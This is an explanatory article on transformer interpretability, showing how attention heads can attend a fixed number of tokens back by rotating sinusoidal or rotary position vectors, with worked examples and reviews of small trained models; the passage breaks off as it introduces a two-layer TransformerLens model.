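# How attention heads find a fixed distance by rotating position representations

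## How an attention head scores positions

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each token, computes a probability for every token that could come next. Attention heads are the components that carry information between tokens. At each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and every earlier one, and copies information from each in proportion to its weight. In some heads the weights depend on what the tokens are. In many others they depend mostly on distance, so that anywhere in the text, the largest weight goes to the token a fixed number of steps back, such as one.

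Finding a token a fixed distance away is harder than it sounds, because a head uses the same matrices at every position. In one proposed mechanism, the network stores each position as points on circles. Moving k tokens along the text then rotates the point on each circle by a fixed angle, and a single matrix can compensate for that rotation at every position. Researchers have looked for this mechanism in toy transformers and full-size language models. Some of the heads they examined fit the description, and others reach a similar result in a different way.

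### From two vectors to one score

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Much of the vocabulary for analyzing transformers comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study by the AI company Anthropic. At each token position, the network keeps a vector called the residual stream. It starts as a vector for the token itself, and each layer reads from it and adds its output to it. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

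A head reads the stream through small matrices that training has fixed. Write x_i for the stream at the attending position i and x_j for the stream at the attended position j. The matrix W_Q turns x_i into a query, W_K turns x_j into a key, and the dot product of query and key is the attention score:

s_ij = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j

As the right-hand side shows, the two matrices affect the score only through their product, W_Q^T W_K. This product is called the query–key map, and it takes the vectors at two positions and returns one number. The map is bilinear, so if either vector is a sum of parts, the score is the sum of the scores of those parts. Vaswani and colleagues also divide each score by the square root of the key's dimension to keep large scores from stalling training. This constant factor doesn't affect the argument and can be absorbed into the matrices.

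Two steps turn scores into weights. The causal mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, so a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The softmax then raises e to the power of each remaining score and divides each result by their sum, so the weights at each attending position add up to 1. Only differences between scores affect the weights, so adding 5 to every score at one attending position changes nothing. Raising a single score by 1 multiplies its weight, relative to the others, by about 2.7.

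A small example has three tokens, "the cat sat", and a stream of two dimensions:

- "the" has the vector (1, 0), "cat" has (0, 1) and "sat" has (1, −1).
- W_Q leaves vectors unchanged, so each query is the token's own vector.
- W_K has the rows (0, 2) and (−1, 0), which gives the keys (0, −1) for "the", (2, 0) for "cat" and (−2, −1) for "sat".

The dot product of the query for "sat" and the key for "cat" is 1 × 2 + (−1) × 0 = 2. The other scores are calculated the same way.

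| Attending token | Score for "the" | Score for "cat" | Score for "sat" | Weights after mask and softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 2 | −2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| cat | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.27, 0.73, 0 |
| sat | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.26, 0.705, 0.035 |

In the top row, "the" has its highest score, 2, for "cat", but the mask excludes "cat" because it comes later, so all the weight goes to "the" itself.

The attention weights determine which positions the head reads. Another pair of matrices extracts a vector from each attended position, and the head adds the weighted sum of these vectors to the stream at position i. Elhage and colleagues stress that one can study these two halves of the head independently. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) keeps the same division, with a "QK unit" for where a head attends. Questions about distance are almost entirely about the query–key half, which computes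 the weights.

### Heads that attend one token back

In the example, "sat" puts most of its weight on the token just before it because of that token's content, not its position. If the text were "cat the sat", the vectors would be the same, and "sat" would still give "cat" a weight of 0.705, even though "cat" would be two positions back. A previous-token head instead attends mainly to the token one position back, whatever that token is.

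Such a head is useful in language models because tokens are often fragments of words, and the vector that enters the network for a token contains no information about its neighbours. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Ralph", which is one token when a space comes before it and two tokens, "R" and "alph", when none does. The vector for "alph" doesn't show whether those letters end a name until a head adds information about the "R".

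The best-understood use is in induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Take a text that contains "Mrs Dursley" early on and has just reached "Mrs" again. An induction head raises the probability of "Dursley" in two stages:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at "Dursley" attends to "Mrs" and writes into the stream at "Dursley" that the token before it was "Mrs".
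2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Mrs" forms a query that matches keys carrying "preceded by Mrs". The match is at "Dursley", and the head copies "Dursley" forward as a prediction.

An induction head can work only after a previous-token head has acted, which explains why Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in transformers with two attention layers but not in transformers with one. Before the previous-token head acts, the first "Dursley" and the second "Mrs" share no information that a score could use, according to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), which describes the same circuit. To test whether the mechanism depended on familiar word pairs, Elhage and colleagues gave their two-layer model a string of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions.

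The previous-token head in that model attended mainly one token back, and to a lesser extent to the present token and the token two back. After correcting an error in their code, Elhage and colleagues found that two of the induction heads drew on another head, which attended to the last several tokens. In principle, a model can implement induction without previous-token heads by doing arithmetic on position vectors, if the stream contains them.

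To find the source of in-context learning, models' ability to predict tokens late in a text better than tokens near its start, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. They report in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that most of this ability appeared in a short phase early in training, when the induction heads also formed. They rate the evidence that induction heads cause most of the effect as strong and causal for small models without multilayer perceptrons (layers that process each position separately), but as medium and correlational for large models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds causal evidence from larger networks, though on an artificial task of predicting synthetic token sequences. With all induction heads switched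 off, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and one of 3 billion did much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads did little or no harm.

Heads that attend exactly two tokens back seem to be rarer. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a model may not need them, since two previous-token heads in succession already carry information two tokens forward. Analysing one head at a time can also mislead. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simpler pieces and finds the previous-token behaviour spread over several heads.

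### Two ways to supply position

The score formula uses i and j only as labels. As a result, shuffling the input to a transformer without a mask only shuffles its output vectors in the same way, as Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze (2021) prove in *Position Information in Transformers*. The model then treats "The cat chases the dog" as an unordered collection of five words. A causal mask weakens this result, because the fifth token can draw on five vectors and the hundredth on a hundred. But in a single layer, the last token's output still doesn't depend on the order of the tokens before it, as the swap in the "cat the sat" example showed. Designers therefore have to supply position separately, and they mostly do so in one of two ways.

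An absolute position embedding is a vector for a token's position, which the model adds to the token's own vector at the input. Vaswani and colleagues computed theirs from a formula. Each pair of coordinates holds the sine and cosine of the position multiplied by a frequency, which is the angle in radians that the pair turns per position. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) compares the pairs to clock hands running at different speeds, with the fast hands separating neighbouring tokens and the slow hands distinguishing distant parts of a text. Vaswani and colleagues chose this form because they hypothesised that it would make attention by relative position easy to learn.

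The vectors can also be learned. They are then stored in a table with one row per position, and training adjusts the rows like any other weights. Vaswani and colleagues got nearly identical results from the two versions in their translation experiments, and kept the formula partly because it might extend to texts longer than those in training. A table has no vectors for positions past its last row. Li points out that nothing in the design of a table makes neighbouring rows similar, so any regular pattern in the rows comes from training. OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 use learned tables.

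Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced rotary position embeddings (RoPE) in *RoFormer*. RoPE encodes position inside every head and adds nothing at the input. After W_Q and W_K have produced the queries and keys, the model splits each of these vectors into pairs of coordinates and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. In the dot product of a query and a key, the shared part of the two rotations cancels, leaving only the offset i − j between their positions. The model usually leaves the value vectors, which the head copies, unrotated. Google's PaLM and Gemma models and Meta's LLaMA all use RoPE, and Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, describe it as a core component of modern transformers for language, images and 3D data.

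| | Absolute embeddings | Rotary embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | adds a vector for each position | rotates queries and keys |
| Where | once, at the input | in every head of every layer |
| Position in the residual stream | yes, from the start | none that the scheme puts there |

A rotary model can also carry position in its stream, although it isn't designed to. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ran rotary models of the Pythia family on 32 sequences of random tokens and averaged the stream at each position, so that only position could differ systematically between the averages. This produced a usable set of position vectors from the middle layer.

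Some models fall between the two schemes. Elhage and colleagues trained models that add sinusoidal vectors to the inputs of W_Q and W_K, so the vectors affect the scores but never enter the residual stream.

### The four parts of a score

With absolute embeddings, the stream that reaches the first layer is a sum, x_i = c_i + p_i, where c_i is the content vector of the token and p_i the vector of its position. Because the score is bilinear, it splits into four parts. With M for the query–key map W_Q^T W_K:

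s_ij = c_i^T M c_j + c_i^T M p_j + p_i^T M c_j + p_i^T M p_j

- Content–content, c_i^T M c_j, depends on which two tokens are involved. The whole of the "the cat sat" example was of this kind.
- Content–position, c_i^T M p_j, lets a particular attending token favour particular places, such as the start of the text.
- Position–content, p_i^T M c_j, lets a particular place favour particular tokens.
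- Position–position, p_i^T M p_j, is the same whatever the tokens are.

Only the position–position part can make a head attend one token back regardless of the text, because no other part depends on both positions, i and j. The other three parts can blur this pattern or add exceptions to it.

Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, plotted all four parts for BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions, on a batch of sentences. The two mixed parts looked uniform across positions. They concluded that a word has little to do with its absolute place in the input, and they built a variant of BERT without the mixed parts, with separate matrices for content and position. It averaged 84.47 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with 82.96 for ordinary BERT trained for equally long. Part of that gain may come from another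 change, special treatment of the marker at the start of each input. BERT also has no causal mask, so its heads face a somewhat different problem from those in a model like GPT-2.

The expansion is exact only in the first layer, and only if we ignore layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer uses it. In later layers, the stream also contains the output of earlier heads, some of which may be positional. The vectors p_i and p_j must then represent everything in the stream that varies with position.

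The head still needs a single fixed matrix M that makes p_i^T M p_j large whenever j = i − k. M has too low a rank to give each pair of positions its own direction in the vector space, as a lookup table would. The models of Elhage and colleagues have a context of 2,048 tokens, which contains 2,047 pairs of neighbours, but a typical head in them has queries and keys of 64 dimensions, so its query–key map has a rank of at most 64. The same few dimensions therefore have to serve every pair. The match can be imperfect, because the score for the token k back only has to exceed the scores of the other tokens that the mask allows, but this has to hold at position 10 and at position 2,000 alike.

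## Sinusoidal embeddings: one matrix for one distance

A single low-rank matrix can pick out the token k back at every position if the position vectors are points on a circle. The simplest case uses one pair of coordinates:

p_t = (cos ωt, sin ωt)

Here t is the position and ω is the frequency. Moving forward one token rotates the vector by ω radians, and its length is always 1.

Let R(θ) be the matrix that rotates the plane by an angle θ. Its rows are (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). Multiplying p_j by R(ωk) gives two coordinates, which the angle-sum identities of trigonometry simplify:

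- cos ωk cos ωj − sin ωk sin ωj = cos(ω(j + k))
- sin ωk cos ωj + cos ωk sin ωj = sin(ω(j + k))

Multiplying p_j by the matrix gives p_{j+k}, the vector for the position k tokens later. The matrix depends on ω and k but not on j, so the same matrix maps the vector for position 3 to the vector for position 3 + k, and the vector for position 3,000 to the vector for position 3,000 + k.

Now use this matrix as a head's query–key map. Both vectors have length 1, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them:

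p_i^T R(ωk) p_j = p_i · p_{j+k} = cos(ω(i − j − k))

The score depends on the two positions only through their offset, i − j, and reaches its maximum of 1 when the offset is k. A rotation by ω therefore gives a previous-token head, and a rotation by 2ω gives a head that attends two tokens back. Applied to counts instead of positions, the same algebra detects when two counts differ by k. Anthropic calls such a map a "twist".

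Either W_Q or W_K can do the rotation, because the score depends only on their product. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), a theoretical paper on how transformers can search graphs, constructs a head in which W_Q copies the position vector and W_K rotates it forward. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, instead rotate the attending position's vector backward, which gives the same scores.

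Vaswani and colleagues observed that for any fixed k, the encoding of position t + k is a linear function of the encoding of position t. They therefore hypothesized that a transformer could easily learn to attend by relative position, though the near tie with learned vectors does little to support this. *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations* (2018) still describes the idea as a hypothesis. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) derives the rotation and concludes that a transformer can easily learn to attend this way. But the derivation proves only that a suitable matrix exists, and experiments on trained models are needed to determine whether training finds it.

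### Many frequencies and aliasing

Real embeddings contain many pairs of coordinates. The original transformer had 512 dimensions, and so 256 pairs. Their wavelengths, the number of tokens per full turn, run in a geometric progression from 2π (about 6 tokens) to 10,000 times that. A shift of k tokens turns each pair by a different angle, its own frequency times k, so each pair needs its own rotation. The query–key map for offset k places these two-by-two rotations along its diagonal and has zeros everywhere else. Its score is a sum of cosines, one for each frequency:

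s_ij = cos(ω_1(i − j − k)) + cos(ω_2(i − j − k)) + … + cos(ω_n(i − j − k))

At offset k every cosine equals 1, so the sum reaches its maximum, n. At other offsets the cosines mostly differ from one another. To see why a head needs them to differ, we can compare, for k = 1, a single frequency of 1 radian per token with a pair of frequencies, 1 and 0.1.

| Offset i − j | Score with ω = 1 | Score with ω = 1 and ω = 0.1 |
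|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.54 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 1.79 |
| 45 | 0.9998 | 0.69 |

Offsets 0 and 2 get equal scores because a cosine is symmetric about its peak, here at offset 1. If such a head put only part of its attention on the previous token, it would give equal attention to the current token and the token two back.

With a single frequency, offsets 7 and 45 score almost the same as the target, offset 1. Offset 7 is six tokens beyond the target, and six radians is almost a full turn of 6.28. Offset 45 is 44 tokens beyond the target, and 44 radians is seven full turns plus 0.018. This is aliasing, in which different offsets score nearly the same because the circle has made almost exactly a whole number of turns between them. Adding the slower circle separates offset 45 from offset 1, because over the same 44 tokens it turns only 4.4 radians. That puts it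 on the far side of the circle, where it subtracts 0.31 from the score.

The second frequency only postpones the aliasing. After 63 more tokens, the fast circle has turned almost exactly ten times and the slow one almost exactly once, so offset 64 scores 1.99. A third, slower frequency would separate that offset from the correct one. *Reasoning by Superposition* points out that exact ties never happen with the standard frequencies, because no whole number of tokens makes a whole number of turns. The correct offset therefore always scores highest, though sometimes by a tiny margin.

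### How large the weights must be

The softmax turns the margin between scores into a difference in attention. Multiplying the query–key map by a constant multiplies every score, and so every margin, by the same constant. The ranking of the offsets doesn't change, but the attention becomes more concentrated. Suppose that the five tokens in the table were the only ones available. Their weights would be:

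| Offset | One frequency, scale 1 | One frequency, scale 10 | Two frequencies, scale 1 | Two frequencies, scale 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.004 | 0.19 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.372 | 0.30 | 0.880 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.004 | 0.19 | 0.008 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.250 | 0.24 | 0.103 |
| 45 | 0.24 | 0.371 | 0.08 | below 0.001 |

At scale 1, the head hardly distinguishes between offsets, even with two frequencies. At scale 10 with two frequencies, it puts 88% of its weight on the previous token. With one frequency, the larger scale removes the weight on the neighbouring offsets 0 and 2, but offset 45 still gets about as much weight as offset 1.

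The rotation angles thus set the distance, while the scale sets how tightly attention concentrates around it. *Transformed CNNs* (2021) describes heads in image models by the same two quantities, a centre of attention and a "locality strength".

*Reasoning by Superposition* gives a lower bound that shows how scale, margin and text length trade off. If the scale is η, the margin over the runner-up is ε, and there are m other tokens, the weight on the right token is at least

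1 / (1 + m e^(−ηε))

In the two-frequency example with 46 tokens, offset 7 has the second-highest score, with a margin of 0.21. A scale of 40 is then enough to guarantee more than 99% of the weight on the highest-scoring token. With the single frequency, the margin is only 0.00016, and the scale must be above 50,000 to guarantee the same weight.

A very slow circle avoids aliasing but puts neighbouring positions at almost the same point. If T is the length of the longest text and the frequency is 1/T, the circle never completes a turn. For T = 2,048, the score one token away from the target is then only about one part in eight million below the maximum. Kong and colleagues remark that this difference would be enough if the head simply chose the highest score, but that a softmax would need extremely large weights to make use of it. A head therefore needs fast circles for a sharp peak and slow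 ones to rule out the false copies of that peak at other distances.

They also show that at least 2 ln T frequencies, spaced geometrically between nearly 1 and 1/T, are enough to keep the margin at or above 0.12 for any T. For a text of 2,048 tokens, that means 16 frequencies, or 32 dimensions, which fits inside a head whose queries and keys have 64 dimensions. By the formula above, a scale of 100 guarantees 99% of the weight on the right token. The proof uses a scale of about 520 at this length, which leaves less than one part in 10^21 of the weight on all the wrong tokens together.

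In both papers, the rotation is part of a larger proof. Kong and colleagues assume that the next token depends partly on the last few tokens, and use one head per distance to copy those tokens to the current position.

The heads in *Reasoning by Superposition* are more selective, attending a fixed distance back only from certain tokens. The input is a list of graph edges, each written as a source node, a target node and a closing token. At each closing token, one head attends two positions back to copy the source and another attends one position back to copy the target. At every other kind of token, these heads attend to the start of the text, where there is nothing useful to copy. This happens because a content–position term adds a large bonus to the score of position 1 unless the current token is a closing token. The rotation itself does not change.

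### Most matrices spoil the pattern

The dot product of two sinusoidal vectors depends only on the offset between their positions, as Dufter and colleagues note. *TENER* (2019), which adapts transformers to finding names in text, points out that it doesn't distinguish direction, so a token three back scores the same as a token three ahead. This matters little under a causal mask, because the later token is unavailable. Both works raise a more serious problem, which is that the dependence on distance disappears once a model multiplies the vectors by separate query and key matrices.

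For arbitrary matrices the objection is correct, and a little algebra shows why. Any two-by-two matrix is the sum of a scaled rotation and a scaled reflection. For one pair of coordinates, the two parts contribute:

- rotation part: a cos(ω(i − j) − φ)
- reflection part: b cos(ω(i + j) − ψ)

The reflection part depends on the sum of the positions, so a head with a large reflection part would favour one distance near the start of a text and another further on. Matrix entries that connect different frequencies have a similar effect.

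A head attends at a fixed distance only if training makes these unwanted parts small. Each rotation angle φ must also be close to its own frequency times the same k. If the angles correspond to different values of k, the score still depends only on the offset, but the cosines peak at different offsets and their sum may have no clear maximum. Both conditions can be checked in the weights of a trained model.

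### Why a straight line does not work

A circle may seem a roundabout way to store something as simple as a position. The obvious alternative is a single number f(t) that grows steadily along the text. The query–key map then shrinks to one number, m, and the score becomes a product:

s_ij = m f(i) f(j)

For a given attending token, m f(i) is a constant, so the score either rises or falls steadily with j. If it rises, the highest score goes to the latest token the mask allows, which is the attending token itself. If it falls, the highest score goes to the first token of the text. No choice of m produces a peak one token back, or at any other chosen distance in between.

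Adding a constant coordinate doesn't help. With the vectors (1, t), the score is a + bi + cj + dij, which is still a straight line in j. The same is true when positions lie along any straight line through the residual stream, in any number of dimensions. The one exception among codes that don't grow steadily is the sequence −1, 2, −3, 4, … with m = −1, which gives its highest score to the previous token because the sign flips at every step. But it doesn't work for longer distances, and the numbers keep growing.

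Layer normalisation can make the straight line work by bending it into an arc. *Transformers trained on proteins can learn to attend to Euclidean distance* (Ellmen, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) studies models that receive the coordinates of points in space. It shows that if a coordinate x enters as the vector (x, −x, 1, −1), the dot product of two normalised vectors is approximately 4 − 2(x_i − x_j)², provided the coordinates are small. Scaling the point (x, 1) to a fixed length moves it onto a circle, and for small x its angle is nearly proportional to x. A rotation can therefore shift positions along the arc as before.

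### A parabola works, at a price

A circle isn't the only curve that allows a fixed matrix to find a fixed distance. Take the three features p_t = (1, t, t²) and a matrix M with the rows (−k², −2k, −1), (2k, 2, 0) and (−1, 0, 0). Multiplying out gives:

p_i^T M p_j = −(i − j − k)²

This score never aliases, because it has a single peak, at offset k, and falls increasingly fast on both sides. For k = 1, the five offsets in the earlier example score −1, 0, −1, −36 and −1,936.

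Transformers can learn scores of this shape. Ellmen and colleagues trained small models on simulated points to output attention that falls off as e^(−d^p), where d is the distance between two points. Among values of p from 0.5 to 4, the error was lowest at p = 2, the squared distance. Measuring distance in n-dimensional space took n + 2 dimensions per head. For positions along a line, that is three dimensions, the same as the number of features in the parabola. The experiments tested attention to nearby points in space, so they don't show that language models use parabolas to attend k tokens back.

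The parabola requires large feature values. At position 2,000, the feature t² is four million. If we drop the terms that are the same for every attended token, a previous-token head at that position gives the correct token a score of 3,996,001 and its two neighbours 3,996,000 each. Layer normalisation adds another problem, because rescaling a vector with an entry in the millions would shrink the token's content to almost nothing.

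Dividing every position by the length of the text keeps the features small, but it also divides the margin between neighbours by the square of that length. This gives the same blunt peak as the very slow circle, because cos x is approximately 1 − x²/2 for small x, so a very slow circle is nearly a parabola over the length of the text. Ellmen and colleagues also mention the drawback that a head has to rescale the linear and quadratic features by different amounts to change the sharpness of its peak.

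### Why bounded codes consist of circles

The circle and the parabola have a property in common: a shift along the text is a fixed linear map. For the parabola, the map takes (1, t, t²) to (1, t + 1, t² + 2t + 1). Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Encoding word order in complex embeddings*, worked out which codes have this property and also stay bounded however long the text becomes. They treated one complex number per position, which is equivalent to a pair of real coordinates. The proof is short:

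1. Suppose that shifting by n tokens multiplies the code g(t) by some number w(n).
2. A shift by n followed by a shift by m is a shift by n + m, so w(n + m) = w(n) w(m).
3. It follows that w(n) = z^n, where z = w(1), and so g(t) = g(0) z^t.
4. If the size of z is above 1, the code grows without bound. If it is exactly 1, the code moves round a circle at constant speed. If it is below 1, the code spirals in towards zero.

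Wang and colleagues then fix the size of z at 1, which gives the circle and also spares them a constraint during training.

The argument carries over to codes with more dimensions. If one matrix A produces each position vector from the one before, then by standard linear algebra the code is a combination of terms t^m z^t, where each z is an eigenvalue of A. The parabola belongs to this family, with z = 1 and powers of t up to 2. If the code must stay bounded, the size of z cannot exceed 1, and positive powers of t cannot appear when the size of z is exactly 1. Circles, constants and inward spirals remain. Spirals shrink as t grows. When z has size 0.99, the vector at position 1,000 has about 1/23,000 of its original length, so a head that read it would work less well as the text went on. A code that serves early and late positions equally well must therefore consist of sinusoids, with constants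 counting as circles of frequency zero.

Real models can relax two assumptions behind this conclusion: that texts have unlimited length and that a head needs an exact linear shift. Texts have a maximum length, so a growing or fading code is possible but wasteful. A head only needs its score to be highest at the right token. Some heads in GPT-2 small, for instance, use the shape of the position curve differently, by reading along its tangent.

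Learned embeddings don't come from a formula, but one can still test them for the property, as Ravishankar and Søgaard (2021) did in *The Impact of Positional Encodings on Multilingual Compression*. For each offset k, they took a stretch of positions and found the orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection) that best mapped its vectors onto those of the stretch k tokens later. They then applied the same matrix to a different stretch and measured the error. With sinusoidal vectors, the error was close to zero.

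Ravishankar and Søgaard ran the test on the learned position vectors of small BERT-style models. The vectors were some way from sinusoidal in models trained only on English, but much closer in models trained on both English and an artificial second language, made by giving English a separate vocabulary and sometimes a different word order. They suggest that training one model on two languages increases the pressure to represent position in a reusable form. Among full-size models, the position vectors of multilingual BERT were also closer to sinusoidal than those of English BERT, though by a narrower margin. The test covers only the embeddings, so a low error means that a rotation is available to the heads, whether or not any head uses it.

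## Small trained models that look back one or two tokens

Small models are useful for checking whether training produces the rotation, because they have few enough weights to inspect directly and an experimenter can choose a task that requires little more than a previous-token head.

### A matrix that steps back one token

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, trained attention-only transformers on block-list tasks. The input is a list of blocks of at most k tokens, and the model has to complete the last block. In the simplest version, the blocks are pairs. After "ab, gh, cd, g" the answer is "h", because "h" followed "g" earlier. An induction head can solve this with the help of a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

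The position vectors are fixed sinusoids, so they lie on circles before training begins, and the model only has to learn the matrix. Each block starts at a random point on every circle, which simulates an unknown amount of irrelevant text between blocks. Absolute positions and distances between tokens in different blocks therefore carry no information, and only distances within a block are useful.

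The matrix M sends each position vector to the one before it:

M p_{i+1} = p_i

On each circle, M rotates by that circle's frequency. M^j applies this rotation j times, which steps back j tokens. Here M turns the attending token's vector back instead of turning the attended token's vector forward, which gives the same scores.

All the frequencies are multiples of 2π/k, so after k steps every circle is back where it began and M^k is the identity. One step back is therefore the same as k − 1 steps forward. The explicit formula for M in the paper's appendix steps forward, but both directions generate the same set of matrices. The cycle causes no aliasing inside a block, because no two tokens there are k apart.

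### Why training stays among the rotations

The main theorem concerns a set of weights. For a head in the first layer, the set contains every weighted sum of these maps:

- the identity on token vectors, which matches a token with copies of itself
- a map C, which matches a token with its usual partner in the training data
- the identity on position vectors, which matches a position with itself
- M, M² and so on up to M^(k−1), which match a position with the ones 1, 2, … up to k − 1 tokens back

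Heads in later layers also have versions of these maps that act on the output of earlier heads. Musat and colleagues prove that if every query–key map and the final output matrix lie in the set, the gradient of the average loss lies in it too. Gradient descent changes the weights by a multiple of that gradient, so weights that start in the set stay in it.

For position, the proof goes roughly as follows:

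1. Turn all the position vectors on one circle by the same angle. Since blocks start at random points, the turned data are exactly as likely as the original data.
2. If the query–key map is in the set, no attention score changes, because rotations of the same plane can be done in any order. The loss doesn't change either.
3. The average gradient must therefore commute with every rotation of every circle.
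4. A matrix that does so consists of one scaled rotation per circle, with zeros linking different circles.

Step 4 removes the reflection parts and cross-frequency entries, which would spoil the pattern. A half turn reverses the sign of every position vector but leaves the token vectors unchanged, so the average gradient of any entry linking a token to a position must be zero. The two parts of the score that mix tokens and positions therefore never develop. The last step reduces the remaining rotations to sums of powers of M, which is possible because there are only k distinct frequencies.

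The weights on those powers can take any values, as in 2I + 3M − M². Depending on the weights, the sum can favour any distance within a block or none. The theorem guarantees that position scores depend only on the offset, and the task determines which offset scores highest.

Ordinary random weights also start outside the set. The theorem shows that training can't leave the set, but Musat and colleagues say they have only empirical evidence that training finds it. The paper makes the setting simpler than a real language model by assuming that the embeddings are mutually perpendicular, each query–key map is a single full-size matrix, and every head writes into its own fixed subspace. It sketches a proof for models that learn where heads write.

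The random block positions probably matter most for the comparison with language models. They make the reflection part useless on average. A model trained on ordinary text always counts positions from the same starting point, so its data doesn't enforce this symmetry exactly.

### What the trained models contain

The main experiment trained a two-layer model with one head per layer for 250 steps. Each input had four pairs and a query, nine tokens in all. The set of allowed weights has 28 dimensions for this model, four of them in the first layer. The model's parameters started out random and became aligned with this set during training. Only four of the 28 coefficients grew appreciably. The one in the first layer was the coefficient of M, and two others completed the induction head. The fourth, the coefficient of C in the output matrix, lets the model answer from memorised pairs.

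To test this interpretation, Musat and colleagues deleted everything in the trained weights except chosen coefficients. They then measured accuracy on rare tokens, where only the context gives the answer, and on common tokens whose pair was missing from the context.

| Coefficients kept | Accuracy from context | Accuracy from memory |
|---|---|---|
| the whole model | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| M and the two others of the induction head | 0.75 | 0.10 |
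| the induction head without M | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| the memorised pairs only | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Keeping only the three induction coefficients also lowered the training loss, from 1.41 to 1.03, so the other weights were raising the loss overall. A model projected onto the four main directions after every training step learned in much the same way as the unconstrained one.

How quickly M grows depends on the data. Once a model has memorised common pairs, examples it can answer from them no longer push it towards an induction head. Musat and colleagues prove that, in the limit of strong memorisation and a large vocabulary, this push shrinks in proportion to the share of examples that the model gets wrong from memory. If only one query in ten used a rare token and common tokens always kept their usual partners, the previous-token head would get about a tenth of the gradient it otherwise would. Repeating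 the relevant pair in the context increases the gradient.

The layer where M grows can also vary. In a three-layer model, an induction head can pair its previous-token head with a matching head in several ways. Across several thousand runs that confined training to seven directions, the starting strengths of two matching directions largely determined which pairing formed, and so whether M grew in the first or the second layer.

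A five-layer model learned the harder task of following a chain of two pairs. Musat and colleagues projected its trained weights onto the set and removed directions one by one, as long as the loss stayed within a limit. The remaining directions included a working circuit and a few extras that slightly reduced attention to irrelevant tokens. The model was trained with AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that the theorem doesn't cover, so the result suggests that the set is useful outside the theorem's conditions.

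These results support the rotation account, but they test an easy shift. All three experiments use pairs, so none of them involves M². If the models use the frequencies that the paper defines, each circle in a two-token block turns by either a half turn or a whole number of turns per token. On the half-turn circles, M reverses the sign of the vector, so stepping back is the same as stepping forward. An experiment with blocks of five or six tokens would better test whether training finds the right angle.

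### A two-dimensional model that separates instead

Liu (2026), in *Sparse attention 4*, trained an even smaller model, with one attention layer and embeddings of two dimensions. It receives four tokens from a vocabulary of 30 and must output the third, the one before the last. Without position embeddings, the model can't learn the task. With a learned vector for each of the four positions, it learns the task fairly well, and its query–key map has these entries:

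| | | |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | −0.41 | 1.35 |
| Row 2 | 0.19 | −2.25 |

During training, the vector of the third position moved in the opposite direction from the other three. The direction that separates them is roughly s = (1, 1). Multiplying the map by s on both sides gives the sum of its four entries, about −1.1. Two positions on the same side of the dividing line therefore get a low score, and two on opposite sides get a high one. Only the third token is on the opposite side from the last token, so the last token attends to it.

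For example, if the third position is at (−1, −1) and the others are at (1, 1), the last token's attention score is 1.12 for the third token and −1.12 for every other token. This puts 76% of the attention on the third token. Doubling the length of the vectors raises that share to more than 99.9%.

The matrix's entries show that it isn't a rotation. It splits into the two parts described earlier, a rotation part of size 1.45 and a reflection part of size 1.20. A pure rotation stretches all directions equally, but this matrix stretches one direction by about 2.65 and the perpendicular one by 0.25. Its output therefore depends mostly on one component of each position vector.

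That is enough for this task because the model only ever predicts from the fourth token, so its head just has to tell one vector from three others. Training doesn't penalise a matrix for failing at other positions, and this one fails at the third token, where a head using the same illustrative vectors would put 47% of its attention on each of the first and second tokens. A rotation is worth learning only when one matrix has to work from many positions.

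Liu argues that the same analysis covers any earlier token, such as the one three back. That is true of this task, but only because the last position is fixed, so the token three back is always the first token. The separating direction would have to separate a different vector from the others, and the head would still not measure distance.

The solution is also approximate. It gets worse, relative to vocabulary size, as the vocabulary or the context grows, and better with more embedding dimensions. Liu takes this as a sign of inefficiency because one number per position should be enough if attention compared positions by something other than a dot product.

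The 30 token vectors in this model spread around a circle because that keeps them as distinguishable as possible, and their order around it is random. A circle among a model's embeddings is therefore no evidence that the model uses it to count positions.

### Heads in a model trained on text

The third model had to work at many positions and was trained on real text. It is a two-layer attention-only transformer that comes with TransformerLens, Neel Nanda's library for studying language model internals. According to TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, its vectors have 512 dimensions, and it was trained on 22 billion tokens, 80% web text and 20% Python code. Every training input began with a special beginning-of-sequence token.

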